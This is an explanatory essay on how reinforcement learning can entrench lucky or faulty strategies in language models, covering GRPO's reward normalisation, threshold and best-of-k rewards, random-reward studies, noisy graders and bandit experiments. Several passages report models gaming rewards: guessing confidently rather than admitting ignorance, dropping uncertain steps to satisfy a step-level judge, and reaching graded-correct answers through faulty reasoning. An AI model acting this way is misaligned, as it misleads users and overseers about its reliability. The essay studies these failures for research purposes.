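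Without the divisors σ₀ and σ₁, this expression would be the true advantage. The divisors add little bias while the model's predictions are spread evenly from 1% to 99%. Once the predictions cluster above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for a confident wrong answer. The predictions then become more extreme, which increases the bias further.

Removing the division by the standard deviation fixed the overconfidence in both experiments, which is good evidence that this step caused it, rather than randomness in general. But the evidence from a real language model comes from one small model and one kind of prediction. The models also stated probabilities rather than choosing between gambles, so the −200 example goes beyond what Bereket and Leskovec measured. The two problems could reinforce each other, since a founder who believes a plan is 99% safe when it is 70% safe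 has more reason to mortgage the house.

### Rewards for passing a threshold

Developers can also discard the size of a result before it reaches the algorithm, by rewarding all attempts above some threshold equally. They might give a trading agent a reward of 1 for any profit over 20% and 0 otherwise, or train further on only the top tenth of attempts.

Russo compares such thresholds with a reward of 0 or 1 that preserves the average. If payouts lie between 0 and 1, a trainer can count each one as a success with probability equal to the payout, such as 90% for a payout of 0.9. A strategy's success rate then equals its average payout. Russo applies both kinds of reward to success conditioning on his hundred slot machines. One machine pays steadily around 0.9, while the others usually pay close to 0 or close to 1.

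The next table shows results for a slightly simplified version in which the 99 volatile machines are identical, each with the middle value of the range that Russo used. The player starts by choosing all the machines equally often, so the steady machine initially gets 1% of the choices.

| Payout that counts as success | Steady machine succeeds | Each volatile machine succeeds | Steady machine's share after one round |
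|---|---|---|---|
| Any payout, in proportion to its size | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 58% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the faithful reward because it separates the machines more sharply, with the steady machine nearly always passing and the volatile ones usually failing. At 0.99, the steady machine's payouts rarely get that high, while a volatile machine passes 6.4% of the time. Both kinds pass equally often at about 0.97, and any higher threshold favours the volatile machines, which are worse.

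Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. At any single choice, the improvement from a threshold, divided by the improvement from the faithful reward, equals

√(action-influence with the threshold / action-influence with the faithful reward) × correlation

Action-influence measures how much the success rate varies with the model's choice. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two rewards. Raising the threshold can increase the action-influence, but it eventually lowers the correlation. When the correlation turns negative, the model gets worse.

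Fresh attempts don't correct this error. Each round at a threshold of 0.99 divides the odds of choosing the steady machine by about four, so on-policy training would abandon it faster than a single pass over old records would. REINFORCE has the same problem, because it raises the average of whatever reward the developer supplies, and here that average is the chance of passing the threshold. If passing is what matters, as in an exam, this is the right aim. But a simulated founder rewarded only for building a billion-dollar company has good reason to take almost any gamble.

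### Aiming for the best of several attempts

Some developers want the best result from many attempts, not the average. In the gambling game of Paster and colleagues, the safe action pays 1, while one gamble pays 5 or −15 with equal probability, for an average of −5. Over eight tries, that gamble would produce at least one 5 in 99.6% of cases, and its best result would average 4.92. An algorithm that aims for the best of eight would therefore choose the gamble over the safe action.

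Rewards of 0 and 1 behave differently here too. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises whenever p does. On a single problem, training for pass@k therefore favours the same strategies as training for ordinary success. Across problems, however, it multiplies each problem's policy gradient by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 8, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets about 120 times as much weight as one that it solves half the time. This directs training towards hard problems, but it also gives more influence to successes that may be lucky, as does filtered imitation that weights all problems equally.

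For rewards of varying size, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use an objective that can favour the maximum:

J = log(average of e^(βR))

Each attempt's weight in the update is e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR), where R is the attempt's reward and β sets how strongly the objective favours high rewards. One excellent attempt can therefore count for more than many decent ones. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) divides the objective by β, which puts it back on the scale of the rewards. The resulting objective approaches the average reward as β approaches zero and the maximum reward as β grows without limit.

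The −200 gamble shows how quickly the preference can change. The safe action scores 0.5 at every β.

| β | Score of the gamble | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −5.26 | Safe |
| Close to 0 | −1.01 | Safe |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | Safe |
| 0.02 | 0.51 | Gamble |
| 1 | 0.99 | Gamble |

Negative values of β make the objective averse to risk. This might discourage inherited gambles, but it would also make the model refuse some good bets. At β = −0.02, the bet that costs 1 and returns 1,000 one time in a hundred scores about −0.5, which is worse than not betting.

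Yuksekgonul and colleagues have a sensible reason to favour high rewards. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on one scientific or engineering problem and returns the best solution it finds. No one uses the trained model afterwards, so its average performance doesn't matter. If the fastest known version of a program takes 2,000 microseconds, cutting that to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, but the two versions would earn nearly the same reward under ordinary training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also worry that a model trained on average reward may settle on safe, fairly good solutions and stop trying risky ones that could lead to a discovery.

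Training ran for 50 steps on the open model gpt-oss-120b, with 512 attempts per step, and cost about $500 per problem. On the H100, a widely used AI chip, the method's program for one calculation ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method also slightly improved the best known bound on a mathematical problem posed by Erdős, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The mathematical problem has no randomness in its environment, so a construction found by a lucky guess is still a discovery.

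A constant β did not work well across tasks, so TTT-Discover adjusts it for each group of attempts. It makes the weights as uneven as if half the group had equal weight and the other half had none. As with GRPO's division, multiplying every reward in a group by ten then doesn't change the update, and one enormous loss can't dominate it. Favouring high rewards also has a drawback even for discovery. *CURIO* (2026), which adds a bonus for unfamiliar directions, notes that a larger β may discourage a model from exploring promising approaches that score badly at first.

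Aiming for the best of several attempts makes sense when failed attempts have minor consequences and someone can identify and keep the best one. The objective could do harm if a developer used it to train a general assistant, because the assistant would then also favor risk in decisions that people make only once, such as mortgaging a house.

### Training on random rewards

If rewards are completely random, every strategy has the same average reward, so an algorithm that aims at average reward should not favour any of them. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO can still change a model's behaviour greatly in this situation. They gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it was correct. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when answers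 were graded correctly.

Much of the gain seemed to come from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also found that making the model begin its answers with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered accuracy by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model whose code was less reliable. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

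Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO takes from PPO. During the updates on one batch, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token that starts at 80% can therefore rise by 16 percentage points, but one that starts at 1% can rise by only 0.2. Even when rewards are random, this could gradually favour what the model already does. In their main comparison, the gains appeared only with clipping, but other runs without clipping improved or got worse by chance.

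Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). When they trained the same model on random rewards, it often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this ratio is, because random changes tend to cancel out over many updates while a small, consistent bias accumulates.

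Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's output less varied, and Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the rise in token probabilities, in both right and wrong answers, to clipping. But Bereket and Leskovec found no effect of clipping on calibration, even with very tight limits. These results are compatible, because a model can be almost certain to write the words "70% likely" and still be right that the chance is 70%.

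Chen and colleagues also saw gains in models outside the Qwen-Math family, including a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning. They suggest that strong models benefit more because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when most answers are right. This may explain why strong models suffer less damage, but not why they improve. Random rewards penalise right answers as often as they reward them, so on average they don't push a model towards right answers, whatever its accuracy.

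Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty grading, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this account, because correct grading had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data.

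The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models. If an evaluation understates a model's starting ability, training can appear to improve the model's reasoning when it has only taught it to answer in the expected format.

Memorised test problems can't account for all the gains from random rewards, though, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study used two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

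| Version that wrote the answers | Version that learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had useful abilities that even random updates could bring out. The gap between the average and best results is just as important. One run reached 80%, but the average gain in its group was only 4.5 points. Judging by the best run alone would overstate the typical gain, just as reading only success stories overstates the chance of success.

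*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause of these gains is still unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. For luck-based strategies, the change in behaviour matters more than the change in test scores. A task whose outcome depends almost entirely on chance gives a model nearly random rewards. Training on such tasks could make a gambling strategy inherited from pretraining more common just because the model already favours it, or because a few early wins reinforced it. A developer could check for this by training several copies of the model on the same tasks with shuffled rewards. If those copies also gambled more, the increase under the real rewards would not be evidence that gambling had earned more reward.

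## Right answers reached by luck or faulty reasoning

A model can get lucky even on a task that involves no chance. If the grader for a mathematics problem checks only the final answer, a model that guesses correctly or makes two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one that solved the problem. Training removes strategies that earn reward unreliably, but it keeps a strategy whose answers are graded as correct, however the model reached them.

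### When guessing earns more than admitting ignorance

Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is right and can either pick one or say "I don't know". Many graders give 1 for the right option and 0 for anything else, so a guess scores 0.25 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. A method that correctly raises average reward will therefore teach the model to guess. Under this reward the model has no better alternative, so guessing counts as a luck-based strategy only if wrong answers do harm that the reward leaves out, such as when a doctor relies on a made-up dose.

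If a wrong answer loses c points, a random guess averages 0.25 − 0.75c. This is zero when c is 1/3, so any larger penalty makes "I don't know" the better answer. A model that can rule out some options has more reason to guess, so it takes a larger penalty to deter guessing.

| Options ruled out | Chance of being right | Average with no penalty | Average with a penalty of 1/3 | Average with a penalty of 1 | Break-even penalty |
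|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model with a chance t of being right breaks even on answering when the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t). A developer who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure should deduct 9 points for each error.

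Repeated training on the same question would eventually teach the model the right option, because the answer never changes, but only the habit of guessing would carry over to new questions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why language models still confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, saying "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. The same is true for models that can search the web when the search doesn't settle the question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored an admission below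 an answer with invented facts.

They prove a result about incentives and survey tests, but they don't measure how much guessing any training run has caused. Their argument is mainly about the benchmarks developers compete on, but a training reward of 0 or 1 creates the same incentive to guess more directly. They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer and the matching confidence threshold, so that one model can answer more or less readily depending on the instructions.

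Other explanations of false statements are compatible with this one, but they suggest that penalizing errors would not fully solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two: a proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input, and the tendency of human raters to reward answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the guessing argument to training on human preferences, where raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. In such training, a penalty for errors has little effect when raters can't spot them.

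A large penalty can also fail because GRPO shrinks it when dividing by the standard deviation, as it did with the loss of 200 in the earlier gamble. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should say "I don't know". In a group with four answers and four "I don't know" responses, the answers have an average advantage of −0.5 before division but about +0.22 after it, so the model would learn to answer despite the penalty.

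*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) tested a direct reward for stating that the evidence was insufficient. Before training, the model did this correctly in 75–85% of cases when invited to and in 25% when not. The reward raised both figures to 100%, while a reward for general reasoning lowered them to 60–75% and 10%. The model's ability to solve problems hardly changed. With only 40 cases per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result fits the view that models report insufficient evidence when they are rewarded for it. A placebo reward lowered the figures to 7.5% and 5%, so training may also erode this behaviour without directly discouraging it.

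### When varied problems weed out faulty reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A grader that sees only the answer can detect the error in the second case but not the first.

*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model answering a physics question about pairs of magnets. The model wrote that the first pair attracted each other because a north pole faced a south pole, but the picture showed two south poles, which repel. The model still chose the right option, and ordinary training would have rewarded the whole answer, including the error.

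Wen and colleagues' theorem implies that training favours whichever kind of reasoning reaches the right answer more often, which depends on the training problems. Suppose a model that simplifies fractions properly makes a mistake 10% of the time. If 95% of the training problems were like 16/64, crossing out digits would work 95% of the time and proper simplification only 90%, so training would favour the faulty method. If the problems covered a wide range of fractions, crossing out digits would almost always fail and training would remove it.

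The format of the question matters too, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The table uses invented success rates and assumes that half the attempts start with sound reasoning. In each round, the model exactly imitates its own right answers.

| Question | Sound reasoning is right | Faulty reasoning is right | Rounds until 99% of attempts are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
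| Open answer | 90% | 2% | 2 |
| Four options | 90% | 25% | 4 |
| Four options, very hard | 30% | 25% | 26 |

Variety also has less effect if the model can tell the problems apart. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that could reason forwards or backwards and trained them on mixtures of two kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning taught them to use whichever direction suited each problem, so the share of forward reasoning closely matched the share of problems that called for it. A model could likewise learn to cross out digits only in fractions where this gives the right answer. It would score perfectly on the training problems while still misunderstanding fractions.

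### How common faulty reasoning is during training

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a 32-billion-parameter language model to check right answers to mathematics problems for faulty steps. They found such steps in 20–40% of the right answers from three models, most often on problems that a model seldom solved. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with faulty reasoning stayed at around 30%.

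Right answers from faulty reasoning can become much more common even if their share of all right answers stays constant. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of right answers still come from faulty reasoning. Right answers from sound reasoning then rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' theorem. But right answers from faulty reasoning also triple, from 6% to 18% of all attempts. If every wrong answer comes from faulty reasoning, the chance that an attempt with faulty reasoning reaches the right answer rises from 7% to 31%.

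Wen and colleagues expected faulty reasoning to become less likely to reach the right answer during training. Their theorem treats all faulty reasoning as one strategy, but a model has many faulty methods, and training favours the ones that most often reach the right answer. Faulty reasoning can therefore become both rarer and more likely to succeed.

Ding and colleagues' remedy gives a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with faulty reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward in a group is then the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, a lucky right answer scores above average and training encourages it. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the same answer scores below average and training discourages it. They chose this design because penalising faulty reasoning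 from the start had slowed early progress, though the early penalty led to better results later.

The table compares ordinary training with this method for a 32-billion-parameter model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method | Right answers with faults, ordinary | Right answers with faults, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
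| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Faults were much more common on the multiple-choice test, and the new method barely reduced them there. The language model that measured these faults had also labelled the data for the smaller judge used in training, so some of the improvement could come from learning to score well with that judge. Ding and colleagues also checked 60 right answers from each version by hand and found faults in 15 after ordinary training and 9 after the new method. This drop agrees with the language model's measurements, but the sample is small.

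Judging the reasoning can also create new ways to cheat. When Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of steps before the first error, the model learned to leave out uncertain steps.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, had people check the reasoning on 100 problems that four trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had all answered correctly. The checkers did not know which version had written each solution. After ordinary GRPO, 32% of the solutions had errors that the model never fixed or gave too little support for the answer. The share was 18% with an added reward for right answers whose reasoning resembled the model's other attempts at the same problem, and 37% with a method that gives more weight to unusual answers.

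Agreement among the model's answers can serve as a signal without a separate judge, but a mistake that the model often makes will also produce agreement. The audit examined the model only after reinforcement learning, so it shows how common faulty reasoning was by then, but not whether training had increased it.

Two other studies followed such problems during training. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a model trained on questions with images wrote reasoning that contradicted its own answer in 6% of cases at step 60 and 19% at step 140. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a number puzzle sometimes stopped writing reasoning and gave only the final equation. Shortcuts appeared in 13.3% of its right answers when it was confident from the start, compared with 6.2% when its confidence grew as it reasoned.

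A model may also not use the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning at different points and measured how much its answer changed. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning was neither influential nor clear enough for another model to work out the answer, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Such a model may still be reliable, but a judge who reads only the written reasoning can't tell whether the model's real method was sound or lucky.

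### Graders that make mistakes

Faulty reasoning can also earn a reward when the grader accepts a wrong answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how many grading errors training can tolerate. Their mathematical model sorts a language model's attempts at a problem into a small number of recurring approaches, some right and some wrong, which compete for probability. The result depends on

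J = share of right attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that flips a coin has a J of 0. In the simplest case, with one right approach and one wrong one, GRPO changes the probability p of the wrong approach at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other terms are positive whenever the model uses both approaches, so J alone decides the direction. If J is positive, the wrong approach gradually disappears. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, the wrong approach takes over. This is the same condition as in Wen and colleagues' theorem, with the grader's acceptance rates in place of the rates at which sound and faulty reasoning reach the right answer.

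Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems and randomly reversing some of the test results. Each figure is the average of five runs. The model's accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
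| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The change was in the predicted direction in every case. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of it may come from another source of error, because the software gave zero reward to programs that exceeded the length limit.

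The paper's title refers to its claim that grading errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, so any grader with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The experiments support the claim about the direction of learning better than the claim about final accuracy, because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models trained with noisy graders were still behind.

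Accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J. The equation predicts the same early in training, when accuracy starts at 12.8%. Learning should then be about 2.3 times as fast with a grader that rejects correct programs as with one that accepts wrong ones, because the rewards vary less. Late in training, the equation predicts the reverse.

The model also implies that if the grader always accepts several approaches, GRPO gradually concentrates on the one that was most common at the start. A faulty method that always reaches the accepted answer could therefore displace a sound one simply because it started out more common.

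Rad and colleagues reversed each test result independently, so no wrong program could pass every time. Real graders often repeat the same mistake. Suppose the tests for a program never include an empty list. The model writes a correct program in 20% of attempts, one that fails only on an empty list in 1%, and other wrong programs in 79%. The grader accepts one in 80 wrong programs, so J starts at almost 0.99.

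After one round of exactly imitating the accepted programs, 95% of the model's programs are right and 5% fail on an empty list. The grader accepts all of these wrong programs, so J is zero and further training doesn't change these proportions. If a strict time limit also causes the grader to reject 10% of right programs, J becomes −0.1, and faulty programs outnumber right ones after 29 rounds. Adding a test with an empty list would make the faulty programs fail every time, and training would remove them.

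## What happened when language models were trained on tasks with random outcomes

Researchers have trained language models on several tasks where chance in the environment affects the outcome, including slot machines, a game on slippery ice, poker and forecasts of real events. Other examples are the tool faults in Sakib's back-office simulation and the gene predictions of Bereket and Leskovec.

None of these studies gave a model a luck-based strategy and then tested whether reinforcement learning removed it. Some models did start with habits that resemble one, such as favoring an option after an early win or copying whatever appears most often.

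### Trusting an early win

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters play a game with 5, 10 or 20 buttons. Each button had a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, and each press added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 3. Each attempt lasted 50 presses. Before each press, the model saw its earlier presses and their rewards.

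Suppose one button pays 0.5 more on average than another. The table gives the chance that the worse button has paid more so far.

| Noise | After one press of each | After 25 presses of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 28% |

At the two higher noise levels, a player who settles on an early winner has therefore often chosen a button that paid well by luck. The untrained models tended to settle early. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they tried about 25%. They mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept pressing one that had paid well.

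This isn't always a mistake. With 20 buttons, a player can press each one only two or three times, which reveals almost nothing at the highest noise level. Schmied and colleagues compared the models with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that chooses the button with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term favours buttons with few presses and is infinite for an untried one. With 20 buttons, the larger models actually lost less reward than UCB, because 50 presses were too few for UCB's early exploration to pay off.

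Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models for 30,000 updates on their own reasoning and choices, using PPO's clipped update. The games came from a pool of 512 with different average rewards, so the models couldn't learn that the green button was always best. At all three noise levels, the 2-billion-parameter model lost less reward to poor choices after training. With ten buttons, the share of buttons it tried fell at first but ended about 12 percentage points higher than it started, at roughly half.

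Reinforcement learning reduced the habit of settling early but left much of it in place. Adding a reward of 1 each time a model tried a new button helped more, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The largest improvement came from making the models try every button once at the start. With this rule, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's results, so it could choose well once it had some evidence about every button.

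Imitation also worked well. The smallest model did about as well as UCB after Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned it on 32,000 of UCB's attempts. Unlike a collection of success stories, these attempts included unlucky presses as well as lucky ones.

The experiment measured how many buttons a model tried, not how often it stayed with a button that had given high rewards only by luck. The habit also involved rewards listed in the prompt. A model might learn to treat such lists more carefully and still recommend mortgaging the house, because that advice doesn't depend on a list of recent results.

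### Copying what appears most often

A strategy can look good because many people use it. Schmied and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem by giving a model a history of random button presses, with the last press repeated up to 100 times, and checking whether it chose the repeated button. They counted a choice as copying only if another button in the history had given a better reward.

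When the history repeated one button many times, the smallest model copied that choice 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest. Schmied and colleagues suggest that copying is a by-product of pretraining, where predicting a repeated word is often correct. Reinforcement learning lowered the smallest model's copying rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high for histories with many repetitions.

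This is the clearest case in these studies of reinforcement learning weakening a preference for popular but inferior actions. But the popularity came from the prompt, and Schmied and colleagues didn't vary how often an action appeared in the pretraining text. The largest model showed little of this preference even without this training, so scale or better pretraining may matter as much as reinforcement learning.

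The 27-billion-parameter model often identified the right button but pressed a different one. Schmied and colleagues asked it to calculate the UCB values and act on them, and it identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one printed response, the model worked out that the untried buttons had infinite value and then pressed green, which it had already tried seven times.

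A language model might likewise explain survivorship bias correctly and then gamble anyway. The paper says that reinforcement learning narrows this gap between explanation and behavior, but it reports the measurement only for the largest model, which was not part of the main reinforcement learning experiments. The smaller models' better choices could come from a narrower gap or from better calculations.

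### A gamble worth taking

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose between a safe option and a gamble. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.15. The gamble gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25 and is the better strategy in the long run, although it usually loses.

The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, received only the options' names, such as Phoenix for the safe one and Dragon for the gamble, and chose once per attempt. According to Wang and colleagues, it first learned to prefer the steady reward and later switched to the gamble. Other measurements from training with PPO fit this account. The spread of rewards was lowest around step 70. Their standard deviation would be 0 if every attempt took the safe option and 0.43 if every attempt gambled. The average reward peaked around step 120.

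Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a change in risk-taking. Reinforcement learning made the model take more risk, which was the right choice because the riskier option had the better average. The result supports the view that training on fresh attempts can favour a better average over more frequent wins. It doesn't show that the same training would stop a model from taking a gamble with a worse average, since Wang and colleagues didn't include one.

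PPO did better than GRPO on this task. Wang and colleagues think this was because PPO's value network smoothed the reward estimates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed. The next table gives the gamble's average advantage in a group of 16 attempts, depending on how many gamble.

| Attempts that gamble | Before division | After division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.09 | −0.75 |
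| 4 | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| 8 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

When every gamble in a group loses, the rewards are all 0 or 0.15. Their standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it turns a small shortfall into a large penalty for gambling. A cautious model trained this way could therefore stay cautious even though the gamble has a higher average reward. The same division favoured a terrible gamble in the earlier example with a loss of 200, because in both cases it favours the option that wins more often.

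In another version of the game, Wang and colleagues named the options after professions, with the riskier-sounding profession as the gamble. They trained the model on a choice between Teacher and Engineer and tested it on Librarian and Trader. The model chose the better option every time when it reasoned first and 81% of the time when it didn't. When the safer-sounding profession was the gamble instead, these figures fell to 68% and 56%. The names' usual associations therefore affected the model's choices, and a model that has learned to favour risky-sounding options could keep choosing them when the risk isn't worth taking.

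### When training collapsed

Training in the game with two options broke down. At the start, the model gave varied reasons for its choices, such as that a phoenix suggests speed and creativity. By step 150, it repeated nearly the same sentence about intending to pick Dragon, without giving a reason. In the profession version, the average length of its reasoning fell from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. The repetition did no harm by itself, because always choosing Dragon is correct in this game. But at about step 170 the size of the updates suddenly jumped, and performance rarely recovered afterward.

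StarPO-S, the proposed remedy, trains only on the quarter of prompts whose attempts had the most varied rewards, and also modifies the update. It delayed or prevented collapse and improved results on most tasks.

In a game of chance, however, this filter can bring survivorship bias back into training. Suppose the gamble won only 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the safe option. A batch has eight groups of 16 attempts, and half of each group gambles. Groups in which no gamble wins have the least varied rewards, so the filter discards them first. In the two groups it keeps, the gamble would win about 22% of the time on average. The gamble would then appear better than the safe option, even though the model was training on its own fresh attempts.

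The filter was harmless in the actual experiment because the gamble really was better. A developer could avoid the bias by using one set of attempts to choose the prompts and another for training, but this would require running more attempts.

### Lucky slips on the ice

Wang and colleagues also trained models on Frozen Lake, the slippery-ice game that Djuhera and colleagues used. In this version, the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else.

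After training, the half-billion-parameter model reached the goal about 21% of the time. GPT-4o succeeded 27% of the time and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 24%, both without training on the game. GRPO was more stable than PPO this time, probably because slips make it hard for a value network to predict the outcome from a position.

In one attempt printed in the paper, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a poor move, slipped in a helpful direction and received a high reward. Such rewards can reinforce mistakes, but Wang and colleagues didn't count how often they occurred or check whether the bad move became more common.

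Fine-tuning the small model on routes found by a search program raised its success to 75% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with no randomness, compared with 20% for reinforcement learning. On Frozen Lake the two methods were almost equal, at 23% and 22%. The search program's routes may not have allowed for slipping, or the slips may have kept success low whatever the model did. Without the best possible player's score, it's hard to tell how much of the failure came from bad luck rather than bad moves.

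### Forecasting events that happen only once

In a game, a model can try the same gamble many times, with a new random outcome each time, whereas a real event such as an election or a court ruling has only one outcome. A developer can generate many forecasts of the same event, but that one outcome determines the reward for all of them.

Researchers usually train forecasters with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average score is

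(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Lower scores are better. The first part is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, and the second comes from luck that no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 70% chance, even a perfect forecast scores 0.21 on average.

If that event doesn't happen, training pushes the model towards forecasts below 70%, even though 70% was right. The push is proportional to the outcome minus the forecast, so a forecast of 0.7 gets a push of +0.3 if the event happens and −0.7 if it doesn't. Over many events with a 70% probability, these pushes cancel out (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0). The model therefore has to average out luck across different questions, which works only if it learns something the questions have in common.

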